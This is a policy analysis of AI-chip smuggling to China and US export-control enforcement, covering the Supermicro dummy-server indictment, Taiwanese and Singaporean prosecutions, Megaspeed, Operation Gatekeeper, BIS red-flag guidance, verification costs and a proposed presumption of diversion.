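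The government ended the de minimis exemption for low-value parcels from China and Hong Kong on May 2, 2025, and from the rest of the world on August 29. A 2025 budget law repeals the statutory exemption from July 2027. Sellers and carriers now have to pay duty on the parcels, and express shipments need customs entries that give the product's classification and origin. A named importer matters for a presumption because the law has to put the burden of proof on someone, and a shopper who ordered one dress could hardly have traced its cotton.

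The change probably did not cause the rise in stops that year, because most of the stops came in the five months to March 2025, before the exemption ended for Chinese goods.

### The Supermicro servers

The largest chip case so far started inside the server maker Supermicro. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. A senior official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described "false documents, staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors, and convoluted transshipment schemes". Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the three deceived it.

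*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* summarizes the indictment. Prosecutors allege that workers often assembled the servers in the United States, and that Supermicro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to a buyer in Southeast Asia, identified in the indictment as Company-1. Brokers then allegedly sent them to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from 2024 onward. They specifically allege that servers worth more than $510 million, sold between late April and mid-May 2025, went to China.

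That is a fifth of the total in about three weeks. The worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule was due to begin on May 15, which may explain the rush.

The share of the remaining $2 billion that reached China is less certain. Epoch AI quotes the indictment's allegation that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Its estimate of total smuggling therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted. Epoch AI also notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the maker's price. A 50% premium on $1.25 billion would be more than $600 million, enough to cover the cost of many dummy servers.

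Prosecutors allege that Company-1 kept the dummies, which were non-working physical copies, in warehouses so that Supermicro's compliance staff would think the real machines were still there. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The indictment describes one auditor who was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space.

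The Commerce Department sent its own officer in December 2025. A day or so before the visit, a camera recorded Sun and others loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them. Prosecutors allege that Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Gizmodo lists the three charges in the March indictment as conspiracies to violate the export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun's plea added a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to November 12 and reports that it requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. It also reports that his sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in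 court on May 3, 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy, but not what Liaw knew. Sun's testimony could help prosecutors show what Liaw knew, because it can provide evidence of a seller's state of mind that paperwork lacks. BIS would seldom have a witness like him in a case against a server maker that merely failed to ask questions.

### A shipment that was not a crime in Taiwan

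In June 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, searched several companies in a separate inquiry into chip smuggling. The sites included a Supermicro office, according to press reports cited in *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices* (Zafar, 2026). Zafar notes that the main obstacle to the inquiry is that re-exporting chips from Taiwan to China is not a criminal offense in Taiwan.

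The prosecutors therefore needed a different offense. On August 24 they indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two local Supermicro employees. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes the accusation as helping to forge documents that covered up the exports. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, 74 of the 130 servers involved entered China. The servers contained B300 chips, one of Nvidia's newest models.

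To convict someone of forgery, a prosecutor has to prove that they made a false document, so the charge could not be used against a dealer who truthfully declared a shipment to China. That dealer would still have violated the EAR, but American officers cannot make arrests in Taiwan. A presumption of diversion written by BIS would not help the Keelung prosecutors, because it would not bind a Taiwanese court.

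Singapore has taken a similar approach, charging its main server case as fraud by false representation. On November 13, 2026, a fifth defendant, the director of a local company, received 41 charges connected with 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). In such a fraud case, the buyer presumably deceived the server supplier. Under a presumption of diversion, the same supplier would have to prove that its servers had not been diverted.

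### Megaspeed

No court has yet heard a criminal case against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose imports were worth more than the servers in the Supermicro indictment. It was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Press reports describe it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, at about $4.6 billion. Epoch AI thinks it is probably not the Company-1 of the Supermicro indictment, because its reported suppliers were Nvidia and Aivres, a server maker other than Supermicro.

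Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, and that Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 in machines at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is 37% of the imports. Some of those chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

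The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on November 16. They reported that Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers checked the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not include the result of the visit or the number of chips.

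Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The company and six other people are still under investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

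Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to officials cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The tracker, updated as late as December 1, listed no charges.

Megaspeed's ownership may matter more than the location of its chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped what it calls a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, every sale of an advanced chip to Megaspeed since November 2023 needed a license, and BIS could prove a violation without finding any missing servers. If not, a case would depend mostly on the 50,000 chips, because renting the other 86,000 to Chinese customers was generally lawful until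 the new data center rule took effect.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Smugglers can also buy chips inside the United States, where the sale is not an export. In Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation based in Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export. According to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas), they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Authorities seized more than $50 million worth. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026.

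Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from the plea deal as having reached China. Other cases in its list imply a price of about $25,000 per chip. At that price, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips, so much of the scheme apparently failed.

Hsu's bank records were more revealing than the shipping papers. More than $50 million for the purchases came by wire transfers that originated in China. The Wire China traced one payment through the court documents. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global, which a supplier's filings described as a subsidiary of a Chinese firm, sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo $1.5 million as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards, each carrying eight Nvidia chips.

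Prosecutors charged two more men, Tom Gong and Benlin Yuan, in the same operation. Gong's co-conspirators allegedly used straw buyers, who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. Workers at American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

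Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. According to the charges against him, after federal agents detained some of the equipment, he directed discussions about a story that would get it released. Sellers will offer stories like that under any rule that lets them rebut a presumption, so reviewers will need evidence other than the seller's account to check them.

### Smaller routes

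C4ADS looked for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of larger contracts. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth a total of $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

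The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the $400,000 price used earlier for one eight-chip server. The 50 shipments together were worth about half a percent of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS warns that it counted only chips that a record named explicitly, so the total is too low. Some traders in transit countries evidently had so little fear of customs that they wrote the chip model on the form.

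Other American prosecutions involve different ways of hiding where chips were going. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in a Tampa case allege that Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, acted as the buyer of chips bound for China. In Los Angeles, other defendants labeled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore at a time when neither destination required a license. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million of servers to China. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the exports to 2023 and 2024. Lui faces three counts.

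### Papers, visits and signed replies

The table shows the most each kind of check could have found in the main cases, if the allegations are correct. The technical check is a signed reply that shows roughly where a chip is.

| Case | Document check | Site visit | Technical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | False leases, if someone had called the landlords | Dummies, if the inspector had opened a box or switched one on | No reply from the dummies; late or no reply from the real servers |
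| Keelung | Forged papers that could pass | 74 of 130 servers missing | Late or no reply from the 74 |
| Megaspeed | Imports of 136,000 chips, and doubtful ownership | A gap of up to 50,000 | The whereabouts of running chips, but not who rents them |
| Gatekeeper | Chinese money behind an American buyer | Nvidia chips under a false label | Nothing from boxed chips; silence after delivery |
| Janford Realtor | A property company with no property deals | Probably no data center | Silence |
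| C4ADS shipments | Chip models named on transit papers | Little, because the chips were passing through | Late or no reply once in China |

Document checks failed where checkers relied on papers that the smugglers supplied, while third parties held more reliable records. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 eight-chip servers would draw about 21 megawatts before cooling, enough to need a sizable grid connection. An auditor could have asked the local utility whether Company-1 had one. Smugglers can forge a lease themselves, but they would need an accomplice at the utility to falsify its answer.

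The Supermicro inspections failed because nobody seems to have tested the machines. Testing a random sample would have been enough. If a quarter of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, an inspector who powered up ten at random would have found at least one dummy about 94% of the time. If half had been dummies, testing five would have found one about 97% of the time. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, because a host who is hiding dummies will point to the real ones.

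A technical check would have helped mainly by giving an earlier warning. If BIS had required every server to send a first signed reply within 60 days of delivery, replies from the servers that Company-1 bought in late April and mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by about mid-July, a month before the 2,107-server count and five months before the Commerce visit. Company-1's cover story was that the servers were in storage, and a stored server cannot reply. Lawful buyers also store servers while they wait for power or cooling, so the rule would have to limit how long a server can stay boxed before the owner has to plug in a sample.

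## What server makers must check before they sell

A server maker has the most power over a buyer before delivery, while it still holds the machines, and most of its legal duties apply then too. It has to screen everyone involved in the sale, look into warning signs and work out whether it needs a license. Since November 19, 2026, it also has to investigate who owns and controls its customers. In the November rule, BIS requires "robust due diligence" on ownership and control from chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries.

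### Names, owners and red flags

The seller first compares the names of the buyer, the end user and any intermediary with the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the BIS Entity List with the blacklists of other US departments. Software can do this in seconds, but a smuggler can get past the check by registering a new company.

Ownership takes longer to check because the seller has to trace it to the ultimate parent and find out where that company is headquartered. The seller may soon have to look for blacklisted shareholders as well. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the affiliates rule's suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. A server maker that takes an order in December for delivery in February should therefore check for blacklisted shareholders when it takes the order, in case the rule is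 back in force when it ships.

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR, a seller that sees no red flags can generally accept what the customer tells it about the end use. A seller that sees one has to ask questions, weigh all the information again, and either clear up the doubt or hold the sale and consult BIS. It may not keep itself ignorant, for example by telling sales staff to avoid the subject of end use. Ignoring a red flag also makes it easier for BIS to prove that the seller knew.

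### The May 2025 guidance

The specific signs for AI chips are in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS lists 11 red flags:

1. The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022.
2. The customer received some before then, but its orders rose sharply afterwards.
3. The customer gives only a home address, for more chips than one person could use.
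4. The company has little or no presence online, or the English and other versions of its website differ suspiciously.
5. The final delivery or installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its parent has its headquarters.
6. The consignee is in a business that rarely needs many AI chips, such as freight forwarding.
7. The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a blacklisted party.
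8. The end user's address is not its own premises but, for example, a virtual office.
9. The purchaser is in a country that requires a license.
10. The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run the servers.
11. A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China.

The first two flags together cover almost every growing AI company. A cloud firm founded in 2023 cannot have received chips before October 2022, and an older one that expanded during the AI boom will show a sharp increase. Because these flags apply to so many lawful buyers, they reveal little about any one buyer. The sixth flag is much more useful. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in the Tampa case say that 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025 through a scheme that used a fake realty company. Any supplier who asked why a realty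 company needed AI chips would have had a reason to stop.

For new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of close US allies, BIS recommends seven steps:

1. Check when the customer was incorporated, particularly if it was after October 2022.
2. Trace its ownership to see whether it has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
3. Compare the order with the customer's line of business.
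4. Tell the customer, before doing business, that the chips are subject to the EAR and which destinations require a license.
5. Get a certificate that names every party and the intended use, and in which the customer promises not to divert the chips to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
6. Get a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers.
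7. Find out whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers, because sites of that size merit extra scrutiny.

BIS also suggests that sellers keep records, including a new customer's business license, the installation address, and whether the customer will use the chips itself, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing time. If the customer plans to resell them, the seller should record the next customer's name and address.

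Most of this file consists of statements by the buyer or its landlord. The only physical check on them is a site visit by the supplier or a certified outside auditor, which BIS recommends as a best practice but does not require. The guidance offers no safe harbor, so a seller that completes all seven steps can still face an enforcement case if it knew the chips were being diverted.

### Who knows what, and who gains

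| Company | What it can know | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Which server maker or distributor bought each chip | Who ends up with the server |
| Server maker | The buyer, the delivery address and the chips in each server | Later resales, and who rents the machines |
| Distributor | The customer's staff, premises and payments | What the customer does after delivery |
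| Cloud operator | Where the machines are and who pays to use them | Who stands behind a renter's front company |

Companies closer to the buyer in the supply chain know more about the buyer, and they often depend more on the sale. A distributor that earns 5% on a $200 million order would make $10 million, which could be more than its profit for the rest of the year. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can refuse the same customer and sell the chips to someone else.

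The Supermicro indictment describes a Southeast Asian buyer that quickly became important to the company, so a compliance officer who questioned it would have been questioning one of Supermicro's best accounts. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that the buyer was already Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. Prosecutors quote a text that Liaw allegedly sent the buyer's executive as new export restrictions approached: "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

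Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, drew a general lesson from the case in a March 23, 2026 letter to the commerce secretary. They argued that BIS can no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026).

### Nvidia's white list

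Nvidia first left much of the checking to the companies that had made the sales. The Information reported, according to Wccftech, that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and that Nvidia had asked Supermicro, Dell and other major distributors to spot-check their customers in the region. Nvidia was already worried that people in China were forging server serial numbers, which would defeat a check based on labels.

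In 2026 Nvidia began examining buyers itself. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) linked the change to the investigations in the United States and Taiwan. Later in July the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Nvidia had sent staff to customers' data centers, verified contracts and interviewed end users.

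More than half of Nvidia's previous Asian customers failed its first review, most of them neoclouds, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Customers that failed can reapply after making changes. The report relies on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

Failing the review does not show that a company smuggled anything. A young cloud firm with real customers could fail because its records are poor, and a well-funded front could pass. The checks still seem to have had some effect. Tom's Hardware reports that the wider crackdown on smuggling has cut the supply of chips in China. Beijing's refusal to let Chinese companies buy the H200 lawfully has also contributed to the shortage, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to Nvidia's checks.

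### Supermicro's compliance programs

Supermicro already had an export compliance program when the alleged scheme began. It had created the program in response to an earlier case, before the government formally brought charges. Gerut reports that Supermicro shipped servers and parts to Iran six times between September 2001 and March 2003 through a distributor in Dubai. According to BIS, one of the company's senior sales executives knew or should have known about the embargo. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty and paid about $455,000 in total to three agencies. None of its founders faced charges. The sentencing memo described the fines as sufficient to deter other companies.

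Eighteen years later, prosecutors allege, servers left by a similar route despite the program, passing through a country where the sale was legal and a buyer that hid the real one. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes a 2024 inquiry in which a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the controls. Court records indicate that the alleged scheme was under way at the time. Eleven transactions are too few to be reassuring, because if 5% of a company's exports were unlawful, a random sample of 11 would include none of them about 57% of the time.

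After the indictment, Supermicro's independent directors conducted a second inquiry with help from a law firm and forensic accountants. On August 20, 2026, the company announced that they had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme (Supermicro, 2026). The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development, and took other action against colleagues, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. The board adopted all the directors' recommendations for its compliance program, but the announcement does not list those recommendations.

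The findings are narrow. "Current" management excludes Liaw, who left the board in March. The directors also found that Supermicro had not "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties. That would be true even if everything in the indictment happened, because the alleged sales went through an intermediary.

Still, the program made the alleged scheme harder to run. Sun allegedly told the others that staging the dummy servers for the August 2025 audit would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. That expense would be small next to $2.5 billion in sales. Nobody can count the diversions that the program prevented, so its value is unknown. A program like this is probably most useful against honest mistakes and deceptive customers, and least useful when a co-founder on the board is part of the deception, as alleged here.

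### An order for 500 servers

Suppose a cloud firm founded in Malaysia last year orders 500 eight-chip servers at $400,000 each. The order is worth $200 million and contains 4,000 chips. At about 10 kilowatts per server, the machines need 5 megawatts, or about 7 with cooling.

The firm raises the first red flag because it is new. Its order is below BIS's 10-megawatt threshold, but the threshold applies to the whole data center, so the server maker would still have to apply the extra scrutiny if the firm rented a hall in a 40-megawatt site. The sale has also needed a license since November 19, because the destination is Malaysia and the firm has no American parent. The server maker would therefore send its file to BIS with the license application.

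| Evidence of genuine use | Who could supply it | How a smuggler could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Power contract and monthly bills | The utility, or the data center's owner | Forge the contract, or use up the power with other machines |
| Floor plan, with racks and cooling | The data center's owner or builder | Submit the plan of a hall that another tenant occupies |
| Installation record, by rack and serial number | The server maker's own engineers | Bribe an engineer, swap labels, or move the servers later |
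| Chip identities | Nvidia's records and signed replies from the chips | Extract the private keys, or move the chips after the first replies |
| Resale terms | The buyer | Sign them and ignore them |
| List of renters | The cloud firm, supported by its bank records | Rent to a Chinese company through a front |

A power bill is harder to fake than a contract. At full load, 500 servers would use about 3,600 megawatt-hours a month, while dummy servers would use none. But a well-funded smuggler could run old machines or heaters instead, which would cost about $360,000 a month at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the smuggled servers sold for 50% more than their list price, as they sometimes do, the premium on this order would be $100 million. The bill is therefore good evidence against a low-budget fraud, but weaker evidence when the smuggler can afford the electricity.

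Signed replies are the strongest item on the list because they come from the chips. The server maker can record which chips went into each server at the factory, and 4,000 replies from Johor signed with the right keys would show that the machines arrived and work.

Neither the replies nor the installation record exists when the server maker signs the contract, so it could ship in batches. If it sent 50 servers at a time and held back each batch until the previous one had replied, it would have at most $20 million of unverified hardware abroad at any time, instead of $200 million. The buyer would get its full capacity later, which matters most if it needs all the servers for one job.

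The resale terms are only a promise, and a shell company with no assets has little to fear from breaking it. The terms are mainly useful as evidence of knowledge. If the buyer will not agree to give notice before reselling, the server maker has a written red flag.

The renters are the hardest to check, because everything else in the file can be true while a Chinese company uses the computing power. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. An inspector could confirm that the chips and building at such a site were genuine without learning who was using the chips.

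If the 4,000 chips were H100s, the Malaysian firm would reach BIS's threshold for "significant" computing by renting about 19% of them to Chinese-owned companies. But BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, so the server maker would need to learn what the renters are computing as well as who they are, and the cloud firm may not know.

### Compared with an importer's file

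Like the importer of 2,000 circuit boards in the earlier example, a server maker needs records from companies it does not control. Both must link their records to particular goods, the importer by production batch and the server maker by serial number or key. One missing record can weaken either file.

The importer's file records events that have already happened, while a server maker's goes out of date as soon as someone moves a machine or signs up a new tenant. The importer also has leverage over most of the people it questions, because they want its next order. The server maker has to question its own customer, who can buy from a seller that asks less unless all sellers have to ask the same questions.

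CBP also wants invoices and production records, whereas BIS's 2025 guidance relies heavily on certificates and attestations. An importer that sent CBP the kind of file BIS recommends would probably lose its case. A server maker, however, can offer better evidence than an invoice, because its servers can confirm their own identity.

### What the checks cost

Official figures cover only a small part of the work. BIS estimates that its license application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. It expected the foundry presumption to add 375 applications a year, which would mean about 186 hours of extra paperwork for the whole industry. That total can hardly include the weeks a company might spend tracing owners and collecting records from a data center.

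No one seems to have published a measurement of what a full customer check costs. As a rough illustration, suppose it takes 80 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, a $5,000 ownership search and a $10,000 site visit, for a total of $23,000. The next table is based on a 5% margin for the seller.

| Order | Value | Seller's margin | Share of margin spent on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 servers | $200 million | $10 million | 0.2% |
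| 10 servers | $4 million | $200,000 | 12% |
| 2 servers | $800,000 | $40,000 | 58% |

The check costs the same whatever the size of the order, so it barely affects a large server maker but can use up most of a small reseller's profit. The shipments that C4ADS found passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia averaged $268,000, and on a shipment of that size the check would cost more than the seller earned. A small reseller would have to skip the check, raise its prices or stop selling to new customers. A thorough check therefore makes the least commercial sense for some of the shipments that most need one.

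Regulators could limit the cost of checking buyers by letting sellers share a check. If one accredited auditor cleared a cloud firm for a year and ten resellers relied on the result, each would pay about a tenth of the cost. Nvidia's white list already works a little like this, although Nvidia controls it and has not published its criteria.

### Objections from sellers and data centers

Sellers complain most about delay and expense. Asia Times (2026) quoted an industry comment that stricter reviews after the Supermicro case would mean "more friction, lower efficiency and higher costs". The complaint is weak for large orders and much stronger for small ones. Asia Times reported that in March Washington was considering a simplified review for shipments of up to about 1,000 high-end chips, which would help small resellers. But the Malaysian firm could then split its order among four companies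 ordering 1,000 chips each, so reviewers would have to look for common owners.

Sellers also argue that nobody can expect them to catch a fraud that fools everyone. Supermicro (2026) told investors in March that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as its own compliance team. Banks and Warren had already responded to a similar defense of Nvidia in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They wrote that Nvidia's due diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced" and called for BIS to conduct independent, in-person checks of end users before it renews licenses. BIS probably has more money for this, because Congress raised its 2026 budget by 23%, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. More visits would help only if the officers tested the machines, which nobody seems to have done at Company-1.

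CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has drawn nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021 and that some analysts expect tighter scrutiny to slow the sector. The government has nonetheless told data centers to comply, and Tan reports that it is preparing an advisory about firms blacklisted by Washington. Malaysian companies have a fair complaint about competition. A cloud company with an American parent can open in Malaysia and receive the same 500 servers as the firm in the example, but without a license, as long as the exporter reports the sale. BIS presumably considers American companies easier to hold to account, but because the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, a Malaysian firm cannot qualify however well documented it is.

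Data center operators also dispute how BIS will add up the computing they sell to Chinese-owned customers. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule counts sales from "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as one, together toward the threshold. An operator with five sites that each rent out 200 H100s to such customers would be under the limit at every site but exceed it if BIS treated the sites as linked. A server maker that delivers to one site would need to know about the other four. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

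## Would a presumption of diversion work for AI chips?

The proposal to carry the UFLPA's presumption into export controls is older than the chip controls. *The next phase of US-China economic and technological decoupling*, published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested it in June 2022, four days before the presumption took effect. The paper argued that the "knowledge requirement" let companies escape penalties for selling to military users in China by "simply pleading ignorance". It proposed presuming that a Chinese entity supports military modernization if it meets a stated criterion, such as state ownership.

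The complaint was partly overstated, since BIS counts willful avoidance of facts as knowledge, and an unlicensed export is a violation even without proof of knowledge. The complaint does fit sales that are unlawful only if the seller knows of a forbidden use. For AI chips, BIS has since gone further than the proposal in one respect, because the headquarters rule requires a license for any buyer with a Chinese parent and gives the seller no presumption to rebut. But neither that rule nor the 2022 proposal covers a Malaysian buyer with no known Chinese parent, and recent smuggling cases mostly involve buyers like that.

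Later proposals put the burden on whoever has the chips. In 2025 CNAS suggested that BIS make foreign owners prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing more. The Chip Security Act would make companies report failed location checks. No bill seems to go as far as treating an unaccounted-for chip as diverted.

The argument for such a rule has five premises:

1. Diversion is common enough in some definable class of sales.
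2. The basic fact that identifies the class is easy to establish and hard to fake.
3. Lawful companies can rebut the presumption cheaply and smugglers cannot.
4. The government can still withhold something after the chips have left.
5. The gain exceeds the cost to lawful buyers and allied countries.

### Is diversion common enough anywhere?

CSET calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorized countries but says nobody knows the exact volume. Prosecutions reveal the routes. For example, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. To judge the risk of the Thai route, BIS would also need to know how many lawful orders go to Thailand, and there seems to be no public count.

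The answer also depends on whether BIS counts companies or money. Suppose 100 new cloud firms in Southeast Asia buy AI servers. Three are fronts that spend $500 million each, and the other 97 spend $20 million each. The fronts are 3% of the firms but 44% of the spending. A presumption against every new firm would be wrong about 97 of them, while one limited to orders above $100 million would always be right, at least until smugglers switched to smaller orders. Known cases are similarly concentrated, with two companies accounting for about 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. But investigators are more likely to notice large schemes, so the list may exaggerate the concentration.

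BIS could instead define the class by what happens after the sale. In the earlier example of 10,000 exported chips, 950 lawful chips and 490 diverted ones answered a location check late or not at all, so only 34% of those chips were diverted. Suppose BIS then gives each owner 30 days to account for the chip, either by getting a signed reply from it or by showing it to an inspector. If 90% of the lawful owners do this and 5% of the smugglers fool the inspector, 95 lawful chips and about 466 diverted ones remain unaccounted for. A presumption that the remaining chips were diverted would be right 83% of the time.

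That result depends heavily on how many lawful owners can produce their chips in time. If only half could, the presumption would be right about half the time. The result also depends on the share of chips that are diverted. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, and 90% of lawful owners produced their chips, the presumption would again be right about half the time. The premise is therefore plausible for chips that owners cannot produce after notice, but nobody has published evidence that would support it for whole countries or types of buyer.

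### A basic fact that smugglers can't fake

An order's destination is easy to establish, but a smuggler can choose a different country. The buyer's founding date is also on record, and BIS tells sellers to look closely at customers formed after October 2022. Megaspeed, which dates from 2015, would have passed that test.

Ownership is harder to establish and easier to hide, and it can mislead when the buyer is in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into US-based, Chinese-owned companies that obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. The first sale here is domestic, so a presumption triggered by the server maker's export would miss it.

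Failure to produce a chip is a better basic fact, because a dummy server has no private key to sign with. CSIS reports that critics worry smugglers could defeat location checks with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. These tricks work against methods that look up an internet address, but they only slow down a timed reply. The remaining danger is that someone could extract the key.

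The presumption would require a network of trusted servers, which CSIS points out does not exist yet. It would also require a register of chip owners. BIS has none, so it would not know whom to notify when a chip stopped responding. Even a new register would not include chips that smugglers already hold, so the presumption would not apply to them.

### Who can rebut, and at what price

If BIS accepted documents as rebuttal evidence, a well-funded smuggler might rebut the presumption more easily than an honest start-up. According to Fox News, prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false documents to show that the buyer was the end user. A front company that can afford forgeries could submit a complete file, while a small cloud firm could fail because its landlord will not sign a statement.

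The rule should therefore ask for evidence that a smuggler cannot fabricate, such as signed replies from the chips, machines that an inspector has switched on, or records that come directly from a power company. This would also make rebuttal cheap for most lawful owners. CSIS puts the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at $25,000 each. Spread over a million exported chips, even the higher server cost is $12.50 per chip per year. These figures exclude the staff who would run audits and respond to failures, and who would probably cost more than the servers.

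CSIS also raises the more serious objection that a chip's failure to respond is weak evidence of diversion, since lawful chips may be switched off or offline. A rule can allow for this by having a failure to respond trigger a notice instead of a penalty. An owner with 10,000 chips in storage could then plug in a sample that BIS selects, and the operator of an isolated data center could allow a site visit.

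The premise holds if the current owner has to rebut the presumption, but it mostly fails if the seller does, because a server maker that has been paid cannot make the buyer switch a machine on.

### What BIS can still withhold

CBP can rely on its presumption because it holds the goods, whereas BIS can only withhold what a company still wants from the United States, mainly new chips, software updates, repairs and permission to buy other American products.

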